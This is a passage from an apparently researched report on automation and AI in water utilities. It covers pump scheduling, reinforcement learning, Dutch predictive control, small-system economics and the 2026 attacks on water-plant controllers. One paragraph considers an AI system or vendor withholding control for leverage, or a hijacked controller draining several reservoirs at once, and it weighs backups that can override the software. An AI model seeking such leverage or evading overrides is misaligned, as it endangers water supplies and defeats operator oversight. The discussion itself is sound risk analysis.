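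The most recent work adds uncertain electricity prices. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) studies a German supplier that has to buy each day's electricity by noon the day before and settle any difference afterwards at a price not known in advance. In simulations with data from 2025, the best policy cut costs by up to 9 percent compared with one that ignored prices. Planning for uncertainty mainly made operation more reliable, and better demand forecasts helped more than better price forecasts. The 9 percent may be somewhat optimistic because the study ignored friction in the pipe to the tank and its price forecasts used wind and solar predictions published only after the noon deadline, although suppliers can buy similar predictions earlier.

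Kley-Holsteg set the bottom of the tank's normal range at about the amount of water customers would use in an hour of unusually high demand if the pumps failed. A utility whose operator lives two hours away would want a larger reserve. A larger reserve leaves less room to shift pumping to hours when electricity is cheap, so an optimiser saves money partly by shortening the time staff have to respond to a breakdown.

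### Learning in a simulator

Instead of calculating a schedule, a utility can use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method from the Drayton Valley example, to learn a rule that turns sensor readings directly into pump commands. Once trained, this rule, called a policy, responds almost instantly, but training it requires a realistic simulator or years of records, and a reward that covers everything the operators care about.

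Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, trained a controller on each of two standard test networks. Each controller could raise or lower the speed of one pumping station at a time, in steps of 5 percent, or do nothing. After a million practice moves, the controller for the larger network, which has 399 junctions and five pumping stations, reached up to 98 percent of a conventional optimiser's score in about half the time.

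This was an important early demonstration, but its task differs from the example town's. Hajgató and colleagues looked for the best pump speeds at a single moment, with no tariff, and penalised any flow into or out of the tanks, although saving money at night depends on that flow. Their controller also used the pressure at every junction, whereas few utilities have hundreds of pressure sensors. Each controller works well only on the network used to train it. Total demand varied between 30 and 110 percent of normal during training, so the example town's hot day, at 133 percent, would be outside the range used in training.

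The reward is also hard to write. Donâncio and colleagues combined pump efficiency, tank level, switching and water quality in one formula. The efficiency term can add at most 1 point a minute, while the software earns 10 points when it first lets the tank fall below 6 metres, which refreshes the water. They don't assume that the weights they chose lead to the best policy, and they suggest that researchers try imitating the operators' tank levels instead. They also point out that the usual way of learning, by trying random actions, conflicts with the need to switch pumps rarely.

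A newer set of test problems, *Gym4ReaL* (2025), includes a simulated water network for a residential town. The learned controller had to meet demand without overflowing the tanks. It behaved more consistently than the only alternatives tested, which were the network's default tank-level rules, random switching and keeping one pump running. A utility that already uses predictive control would want to see the learned controller beat that too. None of these three projects used a learned controller to run real pumps.

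### Predictive control in the Netherlands

Dutch utilities have the longest record of using predictive control in daily operation. They began automating small waterworks in the 1970s, and by 2011 all the country's water supply systems ran unmanned, according to Bakker and colleagues. About half used level control, and the other half used predictive control, mostly introduced after 2000.

Bakker, Rajewicz and colleagues describe the calculation behind one such controller in *Advanced control of a water supply system*. Suppose a reservoir now holds 1,200 cubic metres and has to stay between 600 and 1,800. The software forecasts that customers will use 900 cubic metres in the next six hours and 2,700 in the next twelve. Production must then total between 300 and 1,500 after six hours and between 2,100 and 3,300 after twelve. A steady 200 an hour gives 1,200 and 2,400, which fits both ranges,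 but 150 an hour gives only 1,800 after twelve hours, 300 below the minimum. The software picks the steady rate that can continue longest while keeping the reservoir within its limits.

In 2011, the researchers tested predictive control at five full-scale Dutch systems that already had it. Each ran for one week under predictive control and one week under level control. The table's last column extrapolates the difference between the two weeks to a year.

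| System | People served | Change in energy per m³ | Change in energy cost | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flevoland | 290,000 | −1.0% | −1.7% | about €7,600 |
| Roosteren/Susteren | 180,000 | −5.3% | −7.4% | about €43,000 |
| De Beitel | 100,000 | −3.0% | −4.2% | about €11,600 |
| Eindhoven | 280,000 | −1.4% | −3.2% | about €14,300 |
| Hoogveld | 30,000 | −2.5% | −7.0% | about €3,200 |

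These savings come to between 3 and 24 euro cents per person per year, compared with about $3 in the worked example. One reason is that Dutch power was only moderately cheaper at night. The reported costs imply about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and at weekends and 8 cents at other times. Another is that the software concentrated on keeping production steady. Expensive hours made up 48 percent of the week, and at De Beitel and Hoogveld the share of energy used in those hours fell to just over 48 percent, about what constant pumping would give. In Flevoland, only one of three treatment plants was under predictive control, so the small saving there understates the effect of predictive control.

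Steady production can also make the water clearer, because sudden changes in flow can push particles through the sand filters. *Better water quality and higher energy efficiency* (Bakker and Vreeburg, 2013), the peer-reviewed account of the same experiments, reports that turbidity was 12 to 28 percent lower. Eindhoven's turbidity stayed the same in the original results, and all five systems use groundwater, which was already clear. For some companies, cleaner water may have been a better reason to buy the software than the electricity savings.

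The test ran each method for only one week. During the level-control weeks, warm weather raised demand by 7 percent at De Beitel and 14 percent at Eindhoven. This probably made the predictive software look better by comparison, since pushing more water through the same pipes increases friction. The lead researcher, Martijn Bakker, worked for DHV, the engineering firm that sold the software, OPIR. But the measurements came from working systems, where the software set production without an operator approving each change.

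Bakker and colleagues report that by 2012 predictive control handled 57 percent of the water supplied in the Netherlands, which would be enough for nine or ten million people. Environmental Expert's *Aquasuite*, a product page for the software family that includes OPIR, gives OPIR's share as about 60 percent. This is the vendor's own claim, but it is consistent with the earlier figure.

Vitens, the largest of the ten Dutch water companies, has used the OPIR software since 2003. OPIR forecasts demand for the next two days in 15-minute steps and sends each production plant its setpoint, according to the International Water Association's page *The Aquasuite OPIR tool*. Vitens' procurement notice, *Aankondiging van vrijwillige transparantie vooraf verlenging gebruik, onderhoud en support OPIR* (2026), describes the software as integral to the company's primary operations and deeply integrated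 in its technical infrastructure. The notice announces a direct award to extend OPIR's use, so Vitens evidently did not plan an open competition.

Automation has not removed the need for staff. Haskoning's *Waternet introduces automation across its network*, a vendor's account of its work for Amsterdam's water company, mentions round-the-clock monitoring, with employees working evenings and weekends to keep the supply stable. Waternet adopted predictive distribution partly to reduce that burden.

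The software has wide control over daily output, but an AI system or a vendor would gain little leverage by withholding it. The five test systems kept the old level control as a backup, and returning to it would raise energy costs by only a few percent. A hijacked controller could do more harm, for instance by holding production down in several systems until their reservoirs ran low at the same time. The backup would prevent this only if it monitored the water level itself and could override the software. A backup that took over only when the software stopped working would leave a faulty controller running as long as it kept sending plausible setpoints.

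### Separating the forecast from everything else

At the Gruszczyn waterworks, which supplies part of Poznań in Poland, energy costs fell by 11.5 percent after the utility introduced advanced control. Bakker and colleagues compared three weeks in November 2011 with three weeks a year later. They estimated that forecasting and steadier production reduced the energy cost of producing the water by only 2.7 percent. Most of the overall saving came from pumping the water out at lower pressure.

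Operators had kept the pressure high because they didn't know the pressure in distant parts of the network. Nine new pressure meters showed that it could be lower, and that a pressure-reducing valve was unnecessary. The meters sent their readings only once a day, so the software estimated current pressures from the flow and pressure at the pumping station. It then set the pumps to meet the minimum pressure at whichever point was closest to falling below it. Pump pressure fell by 29 percent, and the researchers calculated that leakage fell by about 20 percent. This method needs a pressure model fitted to recent readings, but no forecast of demand.

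The utility had previously run the plant by hand. Before anyone added a forecast, simple level control in a PLC was enough to run production unmanned. A utility that wants to save labour may therefore get most of what it needs from automation that has existed since the 1970s.

Bakker and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Bunn and Reynolds in which predictive control cut energy costs by 12 percent at four large American utilities. Larger price differences between day and night or less efficient operation beforehand could explain why this exceeds the Dutch savings. Rapp and colleagues' later survey of AI use may have missed such systems, since a utility may not count a demand forecast as AI.

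### Why air uses so much electricity

At an activated sludge plant, bacteria need oxygen to break down organic matter and to convert ammonia, which is toxic to fish, into nitrate. Converting one gram of ammonia nitrogen uses about 4.6 grams of oxygen. Water at 20 degrees Celsius holds only about 9 milligrams of oxygen per litre, so the bacteria would soon use up the supply if the blowers stopped. The blowers must push air to the bottom of a tank several metres deep, and much of the oxygen then escapes in the bubbles. Aeration commonly uses half or more of the plant's electricity.

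Oxygen dissolves at a rate proportional to the gap between the most the water can hold and what it already contains. If the water can hold 9 milligrams per litre, the gap is 7 when it contains 2 and 8 when it contains 1. Keeping the level at 1 instead of 2 therefore lets the same airflow deliver about 14 percent more oxygen, so the blowers can supply roughly an eighth less air. But if the level gets too low, the bacteria stop removing ammonia properly.

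A basic controller measures dissolved oxygen and adjusts the blowers to hold a fixed setpoint, often around 2 milligrams per litre. Ammonia-based control adds an outer loop that adjusts this setpoint using a second sensor, which measures ammonia near the end of the tank. The controller lowers the setpoint when ammonia is low, as it often is at night, and raises it when the morning load arrives. A learned model could improve on this by forecasting the load and increasing the air before the ammonia rises.

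Here too, some sensor errors do more harm than others. A dirty oxygen meter that reads too low makes the blowers waste electricity, but one that reads too high makes them give the bacteria too little air, and ammonia passes into the river. The bacteria that remove ammonia grow slowly, so a plant that loses many of them can take weeks to recover.

Olsson notes that wastewater plants have used automation for longer and more widely than water supply systems have, so a learned controller often has to outperform a fairly good conventional one. In *Data gedreven sturing*, Sol and van der Kamp (2025) describe a treatment plant run by WDODelta, the Dutch water authority for the region around Zwolle. They report that software soon controlled the plant's aeration, recirculation and chemical dosing almost autonomously, and adjusted itself using data from the national weather service. Both worked on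 the project for WDODelta, and they describe AI in production as scarce. Their result supports the claim that such control is feasible, but measuring how much electricity it saves would take a comparison with ammonia-based control, preferably in parallel tanks and through a winter, when the bacteria work more slowly.

### Holding back a storm

Rain creates a scheduling problem where sewers carry both sewage and rainwater. A storm fills the sewers, and pumps controlled by water level send the water to the treatment plant as fast as they can. The final treatment stage often can't handle the peak, so part of the flow skips that stage and goes to the river.

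*Flow intake control using dry-weather forecast* (Icke, van Schagen and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot at the Dutch treatment plant in Bennekom. The software combines a rain forecast, a forecast of ordinary sewage flow and measured water levels in the sewers. When the forecast shows enough dry weather, the software limits the flow from the pumping stations, stores water in the sewers and releases it over a longer period. Icke and colleagues found that this could prevent half of the bypasses of the final treatment stage. The controller runs on the same Aquasuite platform as OPIR, so one vendor's product serves both drinking water and sewage.

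A forecast error can do more harm in a sewer system than at a water tower. If a second storm arrives while the sewers are still full from the first, untreated sewage can overflow into streams or streets. A float switch that starts the pumps at a high water level, regardless of the software's commands, would reduce that risk without affecting the controller on most days.

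## Why trials seldom spread to small systems

The smallest of the Dutch systems that tested predictive control served 30,000 people and saved about €3,200 a year on electricity. More than half of American community water systems serve 500 people or fewer. They would save far less, but many of the installation costs would be about the same. Some large utilities in Rapp and colleagues' survey held back from AI because they wanted people to make the critical decisions, but a small utility may rule it out on cost before considering who should make them.

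### Getting a site ready

A village pump house may lack the equipment, data and engineering support that a learned controller needs. The utility has to install sensors, keep them clean and calibrated, and pay for a link to send their readings to a computer. It needs a year or more of reliable records to train the model. If the model will control equipment, an engineer has to connect it to the PLC, work out what each signal means, set limits and test what happens when the link fails. A utility that wants to run a river plant unattended may also need an engineering report and a six-month trial before the state approves.

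A tender on BidNet Direct shows how much work even ordinary SCADA involves. The buyer wanted a single system to join three existing sites and ten new ones (a master station, two pump stations, two water tanks and five meter pits). The contractor had to supply hardware, software, cellular modems, a new internet connection, spare parts, manuals, installation, programming and training. Very little of this depends on how much water the system pumps; a level sensor, for example, costs about the same on a small tank as on a large one.

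Many small utilities would have more to do before they could try AI. IDEXX Currents' *Small Drinking Water Systems Get Ready for Digital Transformation*, an article in a vendor's magazine, lists internet access, computers, servers and security as necessities and suggests first hiring a consultant to assess the system. It also says that small utilities often keep records on paper. Someone would have to type these in before a model could be trained on them.

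### A saving of $700 a year

The town in the pumping example saved up to $14,000 a year by moving its pumping from day to night. A village with one-twentieth of the flow would pump 90 cubic metres a day, enough for about 250 people, and save about $700.

DPS Telecom, which sells remote monitoring equipment, estimates that a small or medium SCADA system costs $10,000 to $100,000 to buy and at least a few thousand dollars a year to maintain. These figures aren't specific to water, but they give a rough scale. If upkeep costs $3,000 a year, the village loses $2,300 a year, before paying for any equipment. The town has $11,000 a year left after upkeep and recovers a $50,000 purchase in under five years. Even with the largest possible electricity saving, a system would need to serve about 1,000 people to cover the upkeep alone.

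Savings on chemicals would not change this much. The one-well village described earlier uses about 55 kilograms of chlorine a year. RL Core reports a 13 percent reduction in chemical costs at Drayton Valley. If a model cut the village's chlorine use by the same percentage, the village would save about 7 kilograms a year.

SCADA can still be worth buying for other reasons. Gill Creek Mutual Water Company serves about 86 homes in California, and its facilities manager described in TPO (2013) why he wanted SCADA. The company couldn't match its pumping to the electricity tariff. It also spent 32 to 45 percent of its budget on maintenance and repairs, and often learned of problems from customers. Saving labour can matter more than saving electricity. If remote monitoring saved one hour of driving and checking a day, at $30 an hour, it would save almost $11,000 a year.

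These savings come from sensors, alarms and remote control. A learned model would have to add to them, and on an ordinary day a simple timer already moves pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap. Many villages could therefore automate without adopting AI.

### From one plant to the next

If utilities could copy a finished model, they could share the cost of developing it. Dosing models are harder to copy than pump-scheduling models, which transfer fairly well because the same arithmetic applies to every tank and an engineer only has to enter the tank's size, the pump's capacity and a local demand forecast.

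Suppose one plant's model recommends 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre when the river's turbidity is 20 units. (All figures here are invented.) A second plant, whose river carries more dissolved organic matter, might need 45 milligrams at the same turbidity. Its turbidity meter might be downstream of a settling pond, where the reading is lower than at the intake. Its PLC might express doses as a percentage of the pump's full speed, so a setpoint of 30 would run the pump at 30% of full speed. If its operators wash the filters at six every morning, its records will contain a daily disturbance unrelated to the river.

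An engineer can fix the units in an afternoon, but learning how the second river behaves requires data from that river, including during storms. Some useful knowledge may not be in any records. Eric Hill manages the water and sewer utility in Russellville, Alabama. In *Testimony of Eric Hill* (2026), he describes the knowledge a small utility loses when an experienced operator retires, such as which valves to turn first, which pumps run hot and which pipes are most vulnerable in a freeze.

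In *Automating wastewater treatment*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, Anuj Arora argues that utilities should standardise how they build and service plants before adding algorithms, which can find patterns only when plants are consistent enough to compare. Arora runs Neuromod Aqua, which apparently sells treatment plants, so he has a commercial interest in this order. The article gives no data.

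The claim is too strong as a general rule. The software at Drayton Valley learned from a single plant, and Dutch companies used predictive control at about half of their country's water systems without first making them identical. Arora's argument works better for comparisons between plants, such as whether a blower uses more power than similar blowers elsewhere. It also fits small systems better than large ones. Drayton Valley has plenty of its own data, but a village would have to rely on other villages' experience, which is much easier if they use similar equipment. Agreeing on the same sensors, units and signal names might provide much of the benefit of similar equipment without rebuilding anything.

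### Who pays for the controls

Small utilities often have to borrow for new equipment, and their credit is getting worse. Circle of Blue, a water news organisation, reports that S&P Global lowered its outlook for small water and wastewater utilities to negative in 2025, and that small systems accounted for 91 percent of its downgrades that year. Blake Anderson, whose company operates 11 small systems in Arizona, told the outlet that most of them had never managed a capital project above $50,000.

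The main federal sources of money are the state revolving funds, one for drinking water and one for clean water, which includes wastewater. Pew's *States Can Help Upgrade Aging Local Water Infrastructure* (2026) explains that federal grants, a required state contribution and repayments on earlier loans keep money available for new projects. In 2024, Russellville used its drinking water loan to replace telemetry more than 25 years old. Hill reports that the new SCADA system has two cellular carriers, a firewall and multi-factor authentication. Russellville has 26 employees, though, so it is still much better staffed than a village.

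Small systems receive slightly more drinking water money per person than large systems, which serve about 79 percent of the people and receive 73 percent of the money, a share Hill complains about. But small systems also have higher costs per person, and Hill says the paperwork is daunting for a utility without engineers or grant writers. In an analysis of 15 states for Circle of Blue, small systems proposed 61 percent of the projects seeking this money, but only about a third of their proposals reached the next stage.

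Few of the projects involve control technology. The clean water fund supported 179 projects with SCADA, telemetry, smart meters or similar equipment between 2013 and 2023, according to EPA (2024), and 45.8 percent of them were in communities of 10,000 people or fewer. That is about eight small communities a year nationwide. EPA found the projects by keyword search and may have missed some, and the count leaves out the drinking water fund. A loan also helps only with the purchase, so the village has to pay for upkeep from its water bills.

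Federal support for the funds is uncertain. The White House asked Congress to cut them by about 90 percent for fiscal year 2027. WaterWorld's *White House proposes significant cuts to EPA, SRFs in budget proposal* quotes the stated aim of having the money revolve at state level. Congress had mostly reversed a similar cut to EPA's budget the year before, according to Water Finance & Management's *AMWA breaks down White House budget request with more SRF cuts*.

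In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a smaller cut, leaving $1.2 billion for clean water and $911 million for drinking water. Circle of Blue calls this a 24 percent reduction, while Water Finance & Management gives 16 percent. *Continuing Resolution and Funding Landscape* (2025), from the association of state drinking water regulators (ASDWA), lists 2025 levels of $1.64 billion and $1.13 billion, and the cut from those levels is 24 percent. The 16 percent figure may use a different baseline.

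The House cut had not become law by mid-November. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill on 12 November. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that Congress passed no regular spending bill before the fiscal year began in October, and that a stopgap keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. The article concerns military construction, but the revolving funds are presumably in the same position. Neenan (2026), in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, thinks Congress may need another stopgap.

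The end of the extra funding from the 2021 infrastructure law is a much larger change. Smart Cities Dive reported that the five-year supplement was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and *The $43 Billion Water Boost Is Over. Now What?* (Mihaly, 2026) confirms that it has ended. The $43 billion averaged $8.6 billion a year, more than ten times the roughly $650 million that the House committee would cut. Congress reserved part of the money for replacing lead pipes and removing contaminants, so not all of it could have gone to pumps and controls. But a small town that now has to pay for replacing its own lead pipes has less to spend on SCADA.

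### SCADA by subscription

Hosted SCADA avoids much of the initial cost. The vendor runs the central software on its own servers, and the utility pays a subscription. Each site needs only sensors and a small unit that connects over a cellular or similar link. Staff can check the tanks and start the pumps from a phone.

Cottonwood Water District, with 1,200 connections, ran its SCADA system on an operating system that its maker no longer supported. Water & Wastes Digest's *SCADA System No Longer Supported?* (2022) reports that the district switched to a hosted system for less than a quarter of the price of a new conventional one. Another vendor, eLynx Water Solutions, says in *Case Study* that small systems are used to six-figure bids for SCADA.

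Mission Communications' *SCADA Upgrade Brings Big Results for Small Utility* describes a rural utility with more than 2,000 customers, probably the one in the Wastewater Digest article cited earlier. The hosted system was running within two days of installation. Staff now visit the sites only once a day, to add treatment chemicals, so one person could look after more sites.

These are all vendors' success stories, so they leave out utilities that cancelled their subscriptions. But they do describe working installations, which makes hosted SCADA the best-supported route by which automation might reach small systems. It is unclear how far it has spread. High Tide Technologies claims more than 500 clients, equal to about 1 percent of the country's small community systems, and it has several competitors.

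Subscriptions could also make AI more worthwhile for small systems. A vendor with hundreds of similar installations already has their readings on its servers, in the same format. It could add a demand forecast or a pump schedule to all of them at little extra cost per site, and a village that had already bought SCADA to save on driving might welcome saving another $700 a year. This is still a prediction, since none of these vendors mentions a learned model that controls equipment. The same arrangement would give one supplier access to many towns' systems.

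### Fewer operators and ready-made equipment

Staff shortages have the same effect, though less directly than technology companies suggest. Hill expects up to half of water and wastewater workers to leave the industry within ten years. When the town of Hodges, Alabama, lost its only certified operator to a car accident, nobody else there knew how to run the system. A specialist from the state's rural water association arrived within an hour, and the association provided a temporary operator. The town avoided an interruption because a qualified person was nearby. Remote control would have helped only if somebody elsewhere had already known the system.

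Small systems can share an operator without much technology. Anderson's company runs systems with 29 to about 1,100 connections, and a crew can serve them by driving from one to the next. But each additional town makes remote alarms and controls more valuable, and a shared operator can spread the cost of an engineer or a security specialist across them. Each well still needs its own sensors and communications, so sharing staff doesn't remove the fixed cost of a site.

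Packaged plants could lower that cost, because every unit of the same design has the same instruments and control program. The manufacturer could develop a learned controller once and install it in all of them. The plants would still draw from different rivers, so a model for fault detection would probably transfer better than one for dosing. CISA notes that some industrial devices already come with built-in AI, and that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies. A small utility might therefore acquire AI without planning to when it replaces a worn-out controller. There seems to be no published example of a line of packaged water plants in which a learned model controls treatment.

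### What AI agents could change

Much of the cost of integration is skilled labour, which AI agents might reduce. An agent could read a PLC's program, match its signals to a model's inputs, write the connecting code and draft the manual. If half of a $30,000 installation were engineering time and agents did two-thirds of that work at negligible cost, the price would fall to $20,000. The village would still have to buy the sensors and modems, and somebody would have to stand beside the pump during testing to check that it responded correctly. Upkeep of $3,000 a year would still exceed the $700 saving unless agents reduced upkeep as well.

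This is a projection, since the Water Research Foundation found utilities only beginning to pilot agents in 2026. CISA expects vendors to offer devices that use AI to engineer and modify controls. Where AI changes control logic during operation, CISA recommends safety thresholds, checks against other sensors and points at which a person has to intervene. Agents would be most useful to a village with no engineer, which would also be the least able to notice a mistake in the agents' code.

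### What the official guidance asks

Apart from the advice on human oversight and manual fallback, the most important part of CISA's December 2025 guidance for a small utility is the business case. The owner should first check whether an established technology would do the job and whether the organisation can maintain an AI system. A village with one well would usually find that a timer, a float switch and a low-level alarm on the bleach tank are enough.

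A utility that goes ahead has a long list of tasks. CISA advises it to:

- test the system away from live equipment first
- keep an inventory of every component that uses AI
- log the system's inputs and outputs
- set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation
- add AI failures to its emergency plans

The guidance also recommends that senior management, AI specialists and a cybersecurity team share the oversight. In a village, one part-time operator and a volunteer board might have to fill all of these roles. The contributors named in the guidance include BP, Cisco and several security companies, but no water utility.

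A small utility could follow the advice on contracts more easily, because it can question the vendor before signing. CISA suggests asking where the model runs, what data the vendor may use for training, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and whether the operator can switch off the AI features. A single village has little power to bargain over these terms, but a state rural water association could negotiate them for many villages.

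Six authors announced in Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* on 30 September 2026 that they were preparing more specific advice, in a guide to responsible AI use for water utilities.

Existing guidance fits poorly with the cheapest route to automation, hosted SCADA, which needs an outside connection into the controls to let an operator start pumps from a phone. CISA discourages standing access to the control network and warns that combining AI with cloud-based SCADA may add security risks. A village that followed this advice strictly could let the vendor's software monitor its tanks and send alarms, but an operator would still have to drive out to start the pump.

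## Shared controllers and manual fallback in the attacks of 2026

In July 2026, intruders disrupted the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota within two days, and they reached others from New Jersey to Oregon. The utilities had separate owners, staff and pipes, but many had similar controllers connected in similar ways. A connection that lets an operator control a pump from home can also give an intruder control of it. Nearly all the utilities kept the water running because they had some in storage and employees who could run the pumps by hand.

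### How separate utilities come to share a weakness

A town that needs a new pump controller usually hires a contractor, who tends to recommend a familiar model with spare parts nearby. The contractor sets it up much as in the last town, because that is quick and has worked before. Each town's choice is sensible, but a whole region can end up with the same controller and settings. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued jointly with EPA, describes this pattern among the July victims. Third parties had set up similar networks for several of them, so an intruder who succeeded at one could try the same method at the next.

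Utilities also keep their controllers for a long time. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, explains that a utility can't update these devices on demand because the manufacturer has to certify each fix. A known flaw can therefore stay unfixed for years.

Many controllers are at towers and lift stations miles from the nearest office, where a cellular modem is often the cheapest way to connect them. In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed modems that may not appear in any inventory and that routine security scans may miss. A manager can therefore believe a pump station is offline when it is still connected.

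Suppliers are another link between utilities. An intruder who took over a hosted SCADA provider's servers could reach every customer whose pumps those servers can command, whereas one who exploits a common PLC still has to find and reach each device. The July intruders don't appear to have taken over a provider, but a separate breach that month shows some of what a supplier holds. CNA's *Exclusive-Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny* reports that a ransomware group posted what it called nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a small Kansas company that makes controls for wastewater plants. The files named customers and included product diagrams. A co-owner said that they contained no passwords, and the company told customers that the breach had nothing to do with the attacks in the news. Roughly 200 of Micro-Comm's SCADA systems were reachable from the internet, according to Censys,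 a firm that scans for such equipment. The diagrams would not give anyone control of those systems, but they might make it quicker to learn how to misuse them.

The big manufacturers have many more exposed controllers. Jacobs, in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*, cites a Censys scan that found more than 5,200 controllers from the American company Rockwell Automation online, about three-quarters of them (roughly 3,900) in the United States. These controllers are used in many industries, so only some of them run water systems, and they include models that the July attacks did not affect.

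### One expected failure, two different risks

When many separate systems fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure. This kind of failure can make a group of utilities much less safe without changing the average number that fail.

Suppose a state has 100 water utilities, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of losing its controls for reasons of its own, such as lightning or a botched upgrade. On average, one utility a year loses its controls. Now suppose instead that the only danger is a flaw in a controller that 40 of the utilities own, and that there is a 2.5 percent chance each year of somebody exploiting the flaw at all 40 at once. The average is still one utility a year (0.025 × 40).

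| In one year | 100 independent risks of 1% | A 2.5% risk of one flaw hitting 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no utility fails | 37% | 97.5% |
| Chance that more than five fail | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Chance that 40 or more fail | about 1 in 10⁵² | 2.5% |

With the shared flaw, 40 utilities in a state would fail in the same year about once in 40 years on average, whereas with independent risks this might not happen in the lifetime of the universe. In most years, though, the state with the shared flaw looks safer because it has no failures. A regulator who compared the two states using ten quiet years of records could easily make the mistake of preferring the one with the shared flaw.

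The difference matters most when a town needs help from its neighbours. If one town loses its controls to an independent fault, any given neighbour still has a 1 percent chance of losing its own in the same year. With the shared flaw, the chance is about 39 percent, because 39 of the other 99 utilities own the same device. A state with enough emergency crews for five utilities would run short about once in 1,900 years if faults were independent and once in 40 years with the shared flaw.

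When utilities buy different equipment, the worst case gets smaller but the average number of failures stays the same. If the 100 utilities split evenly among four makes of controller, and each make has its own 1 percent chance a year of a flaw that somebody exploits, the average is still one failure a year (4 × 0.01 × 25). An attack would usually hit 25 utilities rather than 100, but the chance of any attack would rise from 1 percent to nearly 4 percent.

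This arithmetic assumes that being able to exploit one manufacturer's equipment doesn't help an attacker exploit another's. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) describes a federal advisory that lists Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens among the targets of one set of hackers. CNA reports that CISA also warned in August of hackers using AI to make their attacks on Siemens equipment easier, although Siemens said its products were safe. If AI makes it easier to learn a second manufacturer's equipment, a mix of manufacturers will protect utilities less than it used to.

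### From one booster station to more than 30 towns

Hackers had attacked controllers at American water utilities before 2026. In November 2023, the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, lost control of a booster station, which raises the pressure for part of a network. The intruders had put an anti-Israel message on the screen of the station's Israeli-made controller. Staff took the system offline and ran it by hand, with no risk to the water supply, according to CSO's *Water system attacks spark calls for cybersecurity regulation*. The group responsible, which calls itself CyberAv3ngers, interfered with at least 75 devices across several industries that year.

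In April 2026 federal agencies warned that Iran-affiliated hackers were again targeting controllers, and they updated the advisory on 22 July. The Minnesota attacks began four days later, on Sunday 26 July. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* reports that the first detection, that same day, came early enough for state officials to warn other towns with similar equipment. Most of the known disruptions followed overnight and on Monday. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reported that more than 30 community systems were affected, and a later count reached 36.

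By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. The intruders changed settings so that staff could no longer monitor or command the equipment, and the consequences included loss of pressure and flooding. The FBI had seen this behaviour on only two models, Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. At least one organisation also found changes to the control programs at several of its sites. This is more worrying than a lockout, because a pump with an altered program may keep running in a way nobody intended.

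In late August, CISA said it had observed malicious activity in July against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector nationwide, and reports came from at least 12 states. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) describes these as utilities, but CISA's wording, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026), is "systems". One utility can have several exposed controllers, and "targeted" may include failed attempts. Even if each exposed system belonged to a different utility, 100 would be about 0.15 percent of the country's roughly 67,000 community water systems and public wastewater plants.

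The best public breakdown of the attacks is Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), a set of charts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists the numbers, which total 55 incidents in nine states: 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one each in Alabama, South Dakota, Oregon, Arkansas and Utah. CSIS rated one attack in Georgia as medium severity and the rest as low or medium-low. Because Musheno relied partly on press reports, states whose officials told reporters more will have more incidents on the map.

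Nearly two-thirds of the mapped incidents were in Minnesota. Small Wars Journal suggests a political motive, since the state is prominent in this year's elections and President Trump often blames its Democratic government for the state's problems. Contractors who used the same set-up in many towns would explain the cluster at least as well, although the FBI didn't say which states it found such set-ups in. Minnesota also noticed the attacks early and looked for more, so it may have found a larger share of its incidents than other states did.

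The campaign was still unusual. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he couldn't recall another that had affected operations at so many targets at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector, as one would expect, since factories and water plants buy the same controllers.

### Who was responsible

By early December 2026, the US government had apparently not formally blamed anyone for the July attacks. Its intelligence agencies were confident by August that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that officials were still debating which group within the Guard was responsible. One of them said the agencies might not want to contradict the president,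 who had said he didn't think Iran was the culprit.

Reports disagree about whether anyone claimed the attacks. In mid-August NPR reported that neither Iran's government nor its well-known hacking groups had claimed them. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* says that CyberAv3ngers did. The group may have made its claim after NPR's report. Even so, the claim would be weak evidence, because CSIS notes that Iranian actors amplify their attacks for publicity, sometimes with false or exaggerated accounts of the impact.

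Official statements since then have remained general. In August the Treasury sanctioned hackers from Iran's intelligence ministry, which is separate from the Guard, and Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, describes intrusions at energy and defence companies. In November the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in writing that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American networks since the war began early in the year. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* lists water among the sectors he named. His statement comes close to an attribution, but it covers months of activity in five sectors and doesn't establish who attacked Braham or Plymouth.

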